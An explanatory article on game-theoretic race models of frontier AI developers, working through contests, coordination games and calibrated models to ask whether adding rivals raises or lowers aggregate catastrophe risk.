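# Can Competition Among Frontier AI Developers Lower the Total Risk?

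## Race models, shared risk and what it means to add a rival

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They compete for customers, investment and market leadership, but they also share a risk, because if one of them lost control of a powerful system, the damage could reach its rivals and everybody else. Economists study whether this competition makes a disaster more or less likely using race models, which are mathematical accounts of rivals who each want to finish first.

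The usual answer is that adding a rival makes catastrophe more likely. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry among more firms raises both its total speed and the risk of catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level.) But "adding a rival" can mean several things, and the same developers might settle into either a fast race or a slow one. Explaining why this matters requires some terms from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

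### Effort and risk

Effort is how hard a developer pushes capability research, the work that makes its systems more powerful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures it as the share of a company's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) that goes into this research. A developer is racing when it works at or near full speed, and pacing when it holds its research to a slower, safer speed. The frontier is the capability level of the leading developer.

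Low effort therefore means slower capability research, not little work on safety. It is easy to get this backwards because in some well-known models developers choose their level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the 2016 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1 and its score in the race is its capability minus that level. In that model, working harder on safety means going slower. Gan separates safety from research speed. The safety share of compute stays at 5 per cent in the baseline, so any compute a lab takes out of research goes to serving customers.

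The shared hazard is the rate at which a disaster may occur at a given moment. Even a small hazard accumulates over time, and Gan calculates that 1 per cent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 per cent. Aggregate risk is the probability that any developer's work causes a disaster that harms all of them. Suppose three companies each run an independent 5 per cent risk. The chance that all three avoid disaster is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so aggregate risk is about 14 per cent, even though each company could truthfully put its own contribution at 5 per cent.

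Developers have two things to gain or lose. The prize, such as a dominant share of the AI market, goes to the winner of the race. The stake, such as a developer's existing business, is what each developer keeps, win or lose, if no disaster occurs. A disaster destroys both. According to a summary of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, causing doom is bad for business, but everyone suffers the consequences whichever firm was responsible.

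A developer's private loss is therefore smaller than the total loss. If three developers each have 100 at stake, a disaster destroys 300, but the developer that caused it loses only 100. The other 200 is the risk externality, the part of the risk that falls on others and that the developer doesn't consider in its decisions. A lab deciding whether to start a risky training run a month early would weigh the full benefit of the extra month against only a third of the industry's loss. The total loss would be greater than 300 because people outside the AI companies would also be harmed.

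### The basic contest

A contest is a model in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* includes lobbying, lawsuits and the award of patents or grants among its examples. The simplest version, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, applies directly to AI. Each of N developers spends some amount on capability research and wins a prize worth V with probability equal to its share of total spending. Developers don't get back what they spent, whether they win or lose.

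Solving the model requires two definitions. A developer's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the others are doing. For example, it could be the training budget a lab would pick if it knew every rival's budget. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Two labs that each devote half their compute to research are in equilibrium if neither would gain by changing its share, say to 40 or 60 per cent, while the other did not change.

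Call one developer's spending x and the industry total X. The developer's expected gain is Vx/X − x. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so the extra unit earns V(X − x)/X² and costs 1. The developer keeps spending until the two are equal. In equilibrium identical developers spend the same amount, so X = Nx, and substituting gives

V(N − 1)x / (N²x²) = 1, hence x = (N − 1)V/N².

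Total spending is N times that, or (N − 1)V/N. The table sets V at 100. Its last column adds to the contest model the assumption that each unit of total spending raises the probability of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Developers | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain of each | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 6.7% |
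| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 8.0% |

Each of the five developers is more careful than each of the two, in the sense that it puts 16 into capability research rather than 25. Total risk is still higher with five developers, because together they put in 80, compared with 50 for the two. Corchón proves the general result that individual effort falls as contestants join, while total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. A company could therefore truthfully point to its own slower pace while the industry became more dangerous.

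The total also depends on whether developers can see what others have spent before choosing. The formula assumes that everyone chooses at the same moment, in which case three contestants spend about 66.7 in total on a prize of 100, and four spend 75. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three contestants who move one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, spend about 78.9. Letting three developers watch one another in this way adds more spending than a fourth simultaneous developer would.

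### How a developer responds to its rivals

Developers' efforts are strategic complements if each wants to do more when a rival does more, as when one lab brings forward a training run because another has done so. They are strategic substitutes if each wants to do less when a rival does more. For example, a company might hold back and let a competitor find out whether a new kind of system is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay entry for this reason.

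In the basic contest, efforts are complements when rival spending is low and substitutes when it is high. With two developers and a prize of 100, the best response to a rival who spends y is 10√y − y, which rises until y reaches 25 and then falls. A developer should spend 16 if its rival spends 4, and 25 if its rival spends 25. If the rival spends 64, the best response drops back to 16 because winning has become too expensive. With three or more developers, the equilibrium always lies in the range where efforts are substitutes. With three, for example, each faces combined rival spending of 44.4 and would cut its own budget slightly if a rival spent more.

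So a contest does not by itself imply the common intuition that one firm's racing makes its rivals race too. That result has to come from another part of the model, and it is often assumed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a rival's progress never lowers the percentage gain in profit that a firm gets from advancing its own technology. They regard this weak form of complementarity as a mild condition, but whether it describes real AI companies is an empirical question.

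### Three ways to add a rival

Suppose one company holds all of an industry's 90,000 chips, and a regulator breaks it into three firms with 30,000 each. The industry now has more rivals but the same total resources, so any change in risk must come from how the firms divide their chips between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study this scenario and find that fragmentation leads firms to put a larger share of the chips into speed.

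Suppose instead that a new company arrives with 30,000 chips of its own. In Gan's model, each lab likewise runs its own frontier on its own compute. The modeller has to decide how much hazard the newcomer adds. Gan's baseline holds industry hazard constant at any given common research share, however many labs there are. This isolates the change in the labs' incentives but is little help in estimating the physical effect of one more lab. Gan also tries giving every frontier a fixed hazard. Research shares can then fall as labs are added, but aggregate risk still rises in each of the calibrated cases, which run from one lab to five. Gan presents this as a numerical result, not a general theorem.

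When a rival enters, average effort tends to fall too little to offset the risk the rival adds. If risk is proportional to effort, a third developer lowers aggregate risk only if average effort falls by more than a third. In the basic contest, it falls by a ninth, from 25 to 22.2.

A newcomer may also join a frontier that the developers share. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed brings no competitive advantage. Each lab's research also moves the frontier for all of them, so each lab takes into account the full hazard its research adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and both failings restore part of the incentive to race.

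In *Racing to Ruin*, the frontier is common in a weaker sense. Technology stays private, and the hazard depends only on the leader. A trailing firm, however close behind, can therefore affect the risk only by changing what the leader does.

The effect of adding rivals depends largely on whether the hazard follows the sum of developers' efforts or the largest of them. In the basic contest, going from two developers to five raises total spending from 50 to 80 but lowers the largest single effort from 25 to 16. The added rivals therefore raise the risk on the first measure and lower it on the second, even though the developers behave identically in both cases. The sum is more relevant when labs pool knowledge, because every lab's spending then advances the frontier. Separate and secret research programmes make the largest effort more relevant, provided that only the most advanced system is dangerous.

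### A slower race or a different equilibrium

Aggregate risk could fall because developers each spend somewhat less on the race within the same equilibrium, or because they move from a high-effort equilibrium to a low-effort one. That move can't happen in the basic contest, since Corchón proves that its equilibrium is unique. Other games have multiple equilibria. Two labs might both race or both pace, for example, because each expects the other to do the same.

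A small game shows when this can happen. Two developers, A and B, each have a stake of 100 and compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses either to race or to pace. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins. For simplicity, pacing carries no risk. Each developer that races causes a disaster with probability p, independently of the other, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

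If both pace, each can expect 150, its stake plus half the prize. A lone racer expects 200(1 − p), and the rival that paced expects 100(1 − p). If both race, each expects 150(1 − p)². With p at 30 per cent the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 150, 150 | 70, 140 |
| **A races** | 140, 70 | 73.5, 73.5 |

A does better by pacing when B paces (150 against 140) and by racing when B races (73.5 against 70). "All pace" and "all race" are both Nash equilibria. Aggregate risk is zero in the first and 51 per cent in the second, even though the companies and the technology are the same. This is a coordination game, and which equilibrium the developers end up in depends on factors such as their expectations of one another. This is known as equilibrium selection.

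With p at 10 per cent the game changes character:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 150, 150 | 90, 180 |
| **A races** | 180, 90 | 121.5, 121.5 |

Now A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They end up with 121.5 each and an aggregate risk of 19 per cent, although both would prefer 150. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but the result is worse for both than cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the term to two countries choosing between baseline and accelerated development. In the situation it describes, either country would lose by changing its strategy alone, though both would gain by changing together.

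By itself, that description fits the racing outcome in both tables. The games differ once both developers are pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would still rather race, so pacing lasts only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In the coordination game, neither wants to switch to racing, so credible assurance that the other will pace is enough.

It is hard to tell the two apart from executives' public statements. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, take it to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did the same. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also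 prefer joint pacing to joint racing. It would be more informative to ask whether a company would keep pacing if it were sure that its rivals were pacing and it could pull ahead. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get, which leaves open the possibility that some companies would not.

In this small game, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 25 per cent, pacing is the only one above 33⅓ per cent, and both are equilibria in between. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern across low, intermediate and high hazard in a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the prize and the stake. If each stake rises to 900 and the prize stays at 100, both thresholds drop to roughly 5 per cent, with a very narrow range between them.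 Pacing would therefore hold at a much lower hazard among developers with a lot to lose.

An added rival can change the equilibria themselves. Suppose a third developer with a stake of 100 joins the two in the first table, again with p at 30 per cent. If all three pace, each expects 133, because the prize now splits three ways. A lone racer still expects 140, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the only equilibria have two developers racing and one holding back, which gives an aggregate risk of 51 per cent. The newcomer therefore raises the risk from zero to 51 per cent if the original two had been pacing, and leaves it unchanged if they had been racing.

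## The case that more developers raise the risk

A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists this as one way competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited so far.

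Competitive pressure explains why a race might be more dangerous than a monopoly, but a single rival is enough to put a slow company at a disadvantage. Showing that three developers are more dangerous than two requires a model of how each developer's choices change as others join.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Under its scoring rule, mentioned earlier, each team's score is its fixed capability minus the safety level it chooses, s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because only the winner finishes.

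A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ (mu). The higher μ is, the more often skill decides the race rather than cutting corners.

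Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

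s = μ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en.

Adding teams lowers the harm a team can expect from cutting corners but doesn't change the gain. With five teams, each team loses four times out of five, and when it loses, its carelessness harms nobody. With e and μ both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Extra teams don't add extra chances of an accident in this model, so the whole increase comes from teams cutting more corners.

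If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on Δ (delta), the strongest team's lead over the second. Suppose the leader's AI is safe with probability s. To overtake, the second team must accept a probability of safety below s − Δ for its own AI, and it gives up the payoff of 1 − e that it gets whenever the leader's AI is safe. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is Δ/e or less, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. Extra teams shrink the average lead from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five, so the leader takes more risk.

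In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then afford to be safe, while weak ones gamble. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
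|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking (low μ), it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

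An added team can also lower the risk. "Racing to the Precipice" reports that this happens when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete. With enmity at 0.5 and μ (the importance of capability) at 5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.6 per cent with three and 1.3 per cent with five. With μ at 2, the risk rises from 19 per cent with two teams to 25 per cent with three and 44 per cent with five. A third team starts to lower the risk once μ passes about 2.7, where the risk with two teams is only about 11 per cent.

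"Racing to the Precipice" states that extra teams certainly make things worse when capability matters little, but its formula implies an exception. If enmity is below one-seventh, a third team slightly lowers the risk however much capability matters, because rivalry this mild mainly produces a more capable winner. An added team therefore helps when the race is already fairly safe or the rivals scarcely mind losing, and neither condition seems likely in a contest for dominance of the AI industry.

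A bigger weakness is that capability is fixed, so skimping on safety is the only way for a team to improve its chances. Real companies can decide how much of their hardware and staff to put into going faster.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model that decision. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. The result described earlier, that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, concerns the conditional risk, which is the probability of doom if somebody reaches AGI.

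A simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the firm that gets there first, and that every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Each firm divides its chips between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to the chips it puts into speed. If it wins, the probability of disaster equals the share of its chips it put into speed. Firms also value a result less the longer it takes to arrive, but assume for now that chips are plentiful enough that this hardly matters.

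With N identical firms, a firm that raises its speed spending by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by (N − 1)/N² percentage points. It also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, so it multiplies the added danger by its chance of winning, 1/N. The ratio of gain to expected danger is proportional to (N − 1)/N, which is one-half with two firms, two-thirds with three and four-fifths with five. The firms settle at a speed share of (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

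| Firms | Share of chips in speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm | Payoff of a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so the industry becomes more dangerous when the same chips are divided among more firms. As in Armstrong's model with no information, a firm with many rivals gives less weight to the danger of its own carelessness because it will probably lose the race.

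The third column shows what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. In the example, the critical size is three. With five firms, each would be better off if AGI never arrived, but a firm that drops out leaves the other four racing. It still faces a 29 per cent chance of disaster and has no chance of the prize, so it expects to lose 29, compared with 14 if it stays in the race.

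Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, likewise says in the UChicago Harris summary that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The summary offers this as an explanation for why executives warn publicly about AI while investing billions in it. It could also explain why they might ask for regulation even if they aren't especially public-spirited, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

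When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but conditional risk falls if the number of firms is below the critical size and rises if it is above. In the example, when chips are so scarce that AGI is remote, each firm puts 25 per cent of its chips into speed, however many firms there are. As chips become plentiful, that share falls towards 20 per cent with two firms, stays at 25 per cent with three and rises towards 29 per cent with five.

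This happens because a firm's hurry depends on what it expects if it doesn't win today. More chips mean that somebody will reach AGI soon. With two firms, a firm that doesn't know whether it will win still expects to benefit from that, so it has less need to hurry. With five firms, it expects to be worse off and can improve its position only by winning, so it hurries more.

A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms by making each of them more impatient. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability. The authors see a role for only one kind of newcomer, a cautious public developer. Their general result supports fewer and better-resourced firms, but it assumes that safety and speed draw on the same scarce resources and that being first is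 worth a great deal.

### A disaster that everyone shares

The firm that races because a disaster would hit it anyway has compared two options and found the same danger in both. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its limit. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. It is worth A in total and is safe with probability q. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The player that deploys first gets most of the value, and the follower gets a share S. Their expected payoffs are:

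- first: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I
- follower: SqA − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the other go first. Going first is better whenever A is greater than I/((1 − 2S)q), however bad the disaster might be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is safe with probability 80 per cent and the follower gets nothing. Each player will then deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster costs 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. If a disaster costs 1,000, that threshold rises to 262.5, but the players still deploy above 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the cost of a disaster rises.

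The pressure to deploy first grows if each player considers itself the more careful one. A player that puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent believes that going first reduces the probability of disaster by ten percentage points. If the disaster costs 1,000, going first is worth 100 to that player, ten times the cost of deployment. The players who fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to deploy quickly.

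The cancellation depends on what would happen if a player waited. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other player will deploy, at the same level of safety. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, holding fire can keep the peace, so the harm of war counts only against attacking and deters it. A developer that expected its rival to wait too would be in a situation closer to the nuclear standoff. Tan accepts Abraham and colleagues' finding that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, and applies the argument only once the race has started.

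The model has only two players, but a small extension suggests why the number of developers matters. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and each rival would deploy with probability 50 per cent if this player held back. With one rival, waiting has an even chance of avoiding the danger altogether, and the player deploys only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. With three rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them hold back is one in eight, and the threshold drops to about 44. The more developers there are, the less reason each has to believe that its own restraint would prevent a disaster. This assumes that newcomers don't make the existing rivals more cautious.

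The result also depends on how much of the value the winner takes. If the follower gets 40 per cent and a disaster causes a loss of 100, the two thresholds in the example meet at 62.5 and the suicide region disappears. If the follower gets half, nobody gains by going first.

### What a month's delay is worth

The risk of disaster doesn't drop out of a developer's decision completely if the developer can lower the danger by slowing down, even while its rivals carry on. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts another month of delay. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, x is the share of a lab's compute that goes to research, and V(x) is the amount by which a month's delay reduces the hazard.

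For each of N identical labs, one more month has three effects:

- **Less hazard.** The lab's own frontier supplies one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the lab's delay saves V(x)/N.
- **A later payoff.** The lab discounts the future at a rate of r a month, so it loses r.
- **Worse odds.** A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards arriving early. When N labs are level, a month's delay costs a lab κ(N − 1)/N² of its chance of winning. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to have if it survives, this comes to κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

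The lab stops slowing down when the saving equals the two losses, V(x)/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V(x) = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the threshold that the left-hand side must clear. The term Nr is large because each lab counts only its own fraction of the hazard, and the term κ(N − 1)π is large because each lab fears losing the prize. If all the labs moved together under a common rule, they would count the full hazard and one of them would still win the prize, so the threshold would be r.

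With a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the hurdle for three labs is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The value of κ means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The calibration gives the following results:

| | Hurdle, % a month | Share of compute in research | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
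|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 labs | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The last two rows match because safety takes 5 per cent of compute and the labs have nothing left to add.

These figures are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates of real danger. The 75 per cent for three labs is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would put exactly half their compute into research. The other rows show how the labs' behaviour changes with the number of labs or with a common rule.

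Gan also recalibrates the model so that three racing labs face a 25 per cent risk, which a common rule lowers to 3.8 per cent. If the starting figure is below about 12 per cent, no positive value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

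The contest accounts for most of the racing hurdle if Gan removes it first. If winning the prize didn't depend on speed, three labs would put 0.33 per cent of their compute into research and the risk would be 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap if Gan first makes each lab count all of its own hazard. The contest and the hazard that labs don't count multiply each other's effects, so the argument depends on both a prize worth racing for and a disaster that would largely harm others.

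The argument also depends on delay being useful. In the calibration, delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Without that learning, a slower lab would only spend longer with dangerous systems, and even a rule common to all labs wouldn't hold research back.

In the baseline, each new lab shrinks the others' contribution to the hazard, so the rise from 53 to 81 per cent comes entirely from incentives. The same rise has a different explanation if each lab carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle is then 0.75 per cent a month for a lone lab, 7.5 for two, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Almost all of the change in a lab's behaviour comes with the first rival. Beyond three labs, each slows down slightly because its expected share of the prize shrinks while the business it could lose stays the same size.

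With five labs, each therefore works at the same pace as it would with two, but together they create two and a half times the cumulative hazard. If two labs had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, five at that pace would have an 82 per cent chance. This is why aggregate risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases.

### Whose carelessness counts

Mattias Polborn, a co-author of the fragmentation result, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models players who decide how far to loosen the restraints on a risky technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful in the contest, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. The risk depends only on the most reckless player. Anyone more careful gives up power without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all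 the players choose the same level of restraint.

A single developer would be safer than two, as in the other models, but adding a third or fourth then reduces recklessness if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. With N developers, the advantage from loosening restraints slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², so it shrinks as developers join, just as each developer's spending does in the basic contest. The potential loss falls much less. Polborn's formula implies that a third developer reduces the pressure to loosen restraints if winning is worth less than avoiding the catastrophe, and increases it if winning is worth more. For a disaster that might kill everybody, it seems more natural to assume that winning is worth less. With any number of developers, the model also has a worse equilibrium in which they all abandon restraint completely.

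In Armstrong's model, a losing team never finishes its system, so it can't cause a disaster. A team with many rivals can therefore discount the danger of its own recklessness, since it will probably lose. A reckless player in Polborn's model can't do this, because it can destroy everyone even if it would have come last. Polborn's assumption looks more realistic for a lab that could lose control of a system during internal testing, long before anyone knows who has won.

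That doesn't settle whether more labs are safer, because Polborn also assumes that a second lab working at the same level adds no danger beyond the first lab's. This makes sense if the hazard lies in the technology, so that a given level of power is either safe or fatal whichever lab reaches it, but less sense if accidents depend on each lab's own security, staff and luck. Five labs would then have five separate chances of an accident, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab.

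## The case that added rivals can lower the risk

### A smaller prize

In the basic contest, the prize stays at 100 however many developers compete. In most markets, though, rivals sell similar products and push prices down, so even the most successful company earns less than it would with fewer competitors. Developers have less reason to race for a smaller prize. If the prize shrinks fast enough as more developers join, their total spending falls.

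If V(N) is the prize when there are N developers, total spending is (N − 1)V(N)/N. The table uses V(N) = 200/N, so the prize with two developers is again 100. It also keeps the assumption that each unit of spending adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

| Developers | Prize | Spending by each | Total spending | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 66.7 | 14.8 | 44.4 | 4.4% |
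| 5 | 40 | 6.4 | 32 | 3.2% |

With a fixed prize, the same increase from two developers to five raised total spending from 50 to 80.

Total spending can fall even if the prize shrinks more slowly than this. When one more developer joins N others, spending falls if the prize drops by more than 1/N² of its value. A third developer would have to reduce the prize by more than a quarter, but a fifth only by more than a sixteenth. A second developer always adds to spending, because a company with no rivals has nobody to outspend. In this model, a race among many developers can therefore be safer than a race between two, but never safer than a monopoly.

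This argument assumes that the losers stay in business and compete with the winner. If the winner instead gains a lasting monopoly, the losers cannot push its prices down, and it earns as much after beating ten rivals as after beating one. The prize is then fixed, so each added developer raises total spending, as before.

Choi and colleagues describe several ways an early lead could last. A developer with more users collects more data for improving its models, and one with better models can use them to speed up its research. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the argument by Hagiu and Wright (2025) that the data advantage may be weaker when data isn't exclusive or when learning from it soon levels off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions more generally whether the winner of the race could completely dominate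 the losers.

Even a shrinking prize might not be enough. Suppose the prize in Gan's model fell at the same rate, from three times a lab's stake with three labs to 1.8 times with five. The hurdle for accepting another month of delay would still rise from 8.3 to 9.2 per cent a month, because each lab would count a smaller share of the hazard even though it had less to win. Competition may also shrink developers' stakes, and companies with less to lose have less reason to be careful, a problem familiar from banking.

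### Staying out of the race

A developer can also respond to a crowded race by staying out. Suppose k developers race and share a prize Π. Every developer, racing or not, has a stake B that it loses if there is a disaster. Each racer adds a cumulative hazard of h, so the probability of avoiding disaster is e^(−kh).

A developer that joins as the kth racer expects e^(−kh)(Π/k + B). If it stays out, it wins nothing, but there is one racer fewer, and it expects e^(−(k − 1)h)B. Joining is worthwhile as long as

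k ≤ Π/(B(e^h − 1)).

With Π at 3, B at 1 and h at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so four developers race.

| Racers | Payoff of the last to join | Its payoff if it stays out | Aggregate risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 92% |

A fifth developer does slightly better by staying out, and so does every developer after it. The risk therefore stops rising at 86 per cent but doesn't fall. Each of the four racers would be much better off if nobody raced, because it would then keep its whole stake of 1.

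The ratio of prize to stake, Π/B, limits the risk. Because e^h − 1 is always greater than h, the racers' combined hazard can't exceed this ratio. That caps the risk at 95 per cent when the prize is three times the stake and at 9.5 per cent when it is a tenth of the stake, however many developers there are. Staying out therefore offers much protection only if developers have far more to lose than to win.

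New companies are the least likely to fit that description. A start-up with no existing business has a stake close to zero, so it would join any race. In the example, one start-up would displace an established company, because the established companies stay out once there are more than four racers. Five start-ups would raise the risk to 92 per cent.

The example also assumes that staying out removes a developer's own hazard from the total. In the situation Dziuda describes in the UChicago Harris summary, somebody else reaches AGI anyway, so a firm gains no safety by leaving. The two assumptions lead to very different results when the potential loss grows. Doubling every stake to 2 would cut the number of racers in the example from four to two, but in Tan's model a larger loss doesn't deter anyone. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a higher existential risk makes people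 more impatient and so less inclined to invest in reducing it.

An added rival can lower the risk if developers that stay out of the race still reduce the prize, perhaps by selling ordinary AI products that compete with the racers'. Suppose the prize is 12/N, where N is the number of developers, including those that don't race. With four developers, all four race and the aggregate risk is 86 per cent. With six, three race and the risk is 78 per cent. With eight, two race and the risk is 63 per cent. This effect requires the winner's market to stay open to competition, so a lasting monopoly would rule it out too.

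### Letting a rival test first

A developer might want to sell a new kind of AI system without being the first to release it. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a system ready and must either release it now or wait. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. The two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, because developers use similar methods and often build on the same underlying models.

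The model has two periods. A firm that releases its system in the first period learns for certain whether it is safe. The firm keeps selling a safe system, but an unsafe one causes a disaster, and the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. A firm that waits runs a beta test, a trial before commercial release that may miss a danger but never flags a safe system as dangerous. The waiting firm can also see what happened to its rival. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally. A firm that releases a safe system early and alone keeps a share k of the market, more than half, even after its rival enters.

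Choi and colleagues compare competition with what the two firms would do if they chose their release dates together to maximise joint profit. They focus on cases where releasing an untested system loses money on average in a single period, because otherwise the firms would always gain jointly from releasing early.

Suppose that a firm with the whole market earns 100 in each period from a safe system and pays 100 after a disaster. The systems have a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and they are either both safe or both unsafe. Beta testing is perfect, and the first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market. The model then gives these payoffs, A's first:

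| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 22.5, 22.5 | 13.5, 21.5 |
| **A releases early** | 21.5, 13.5 | 17.5, 17.5 |

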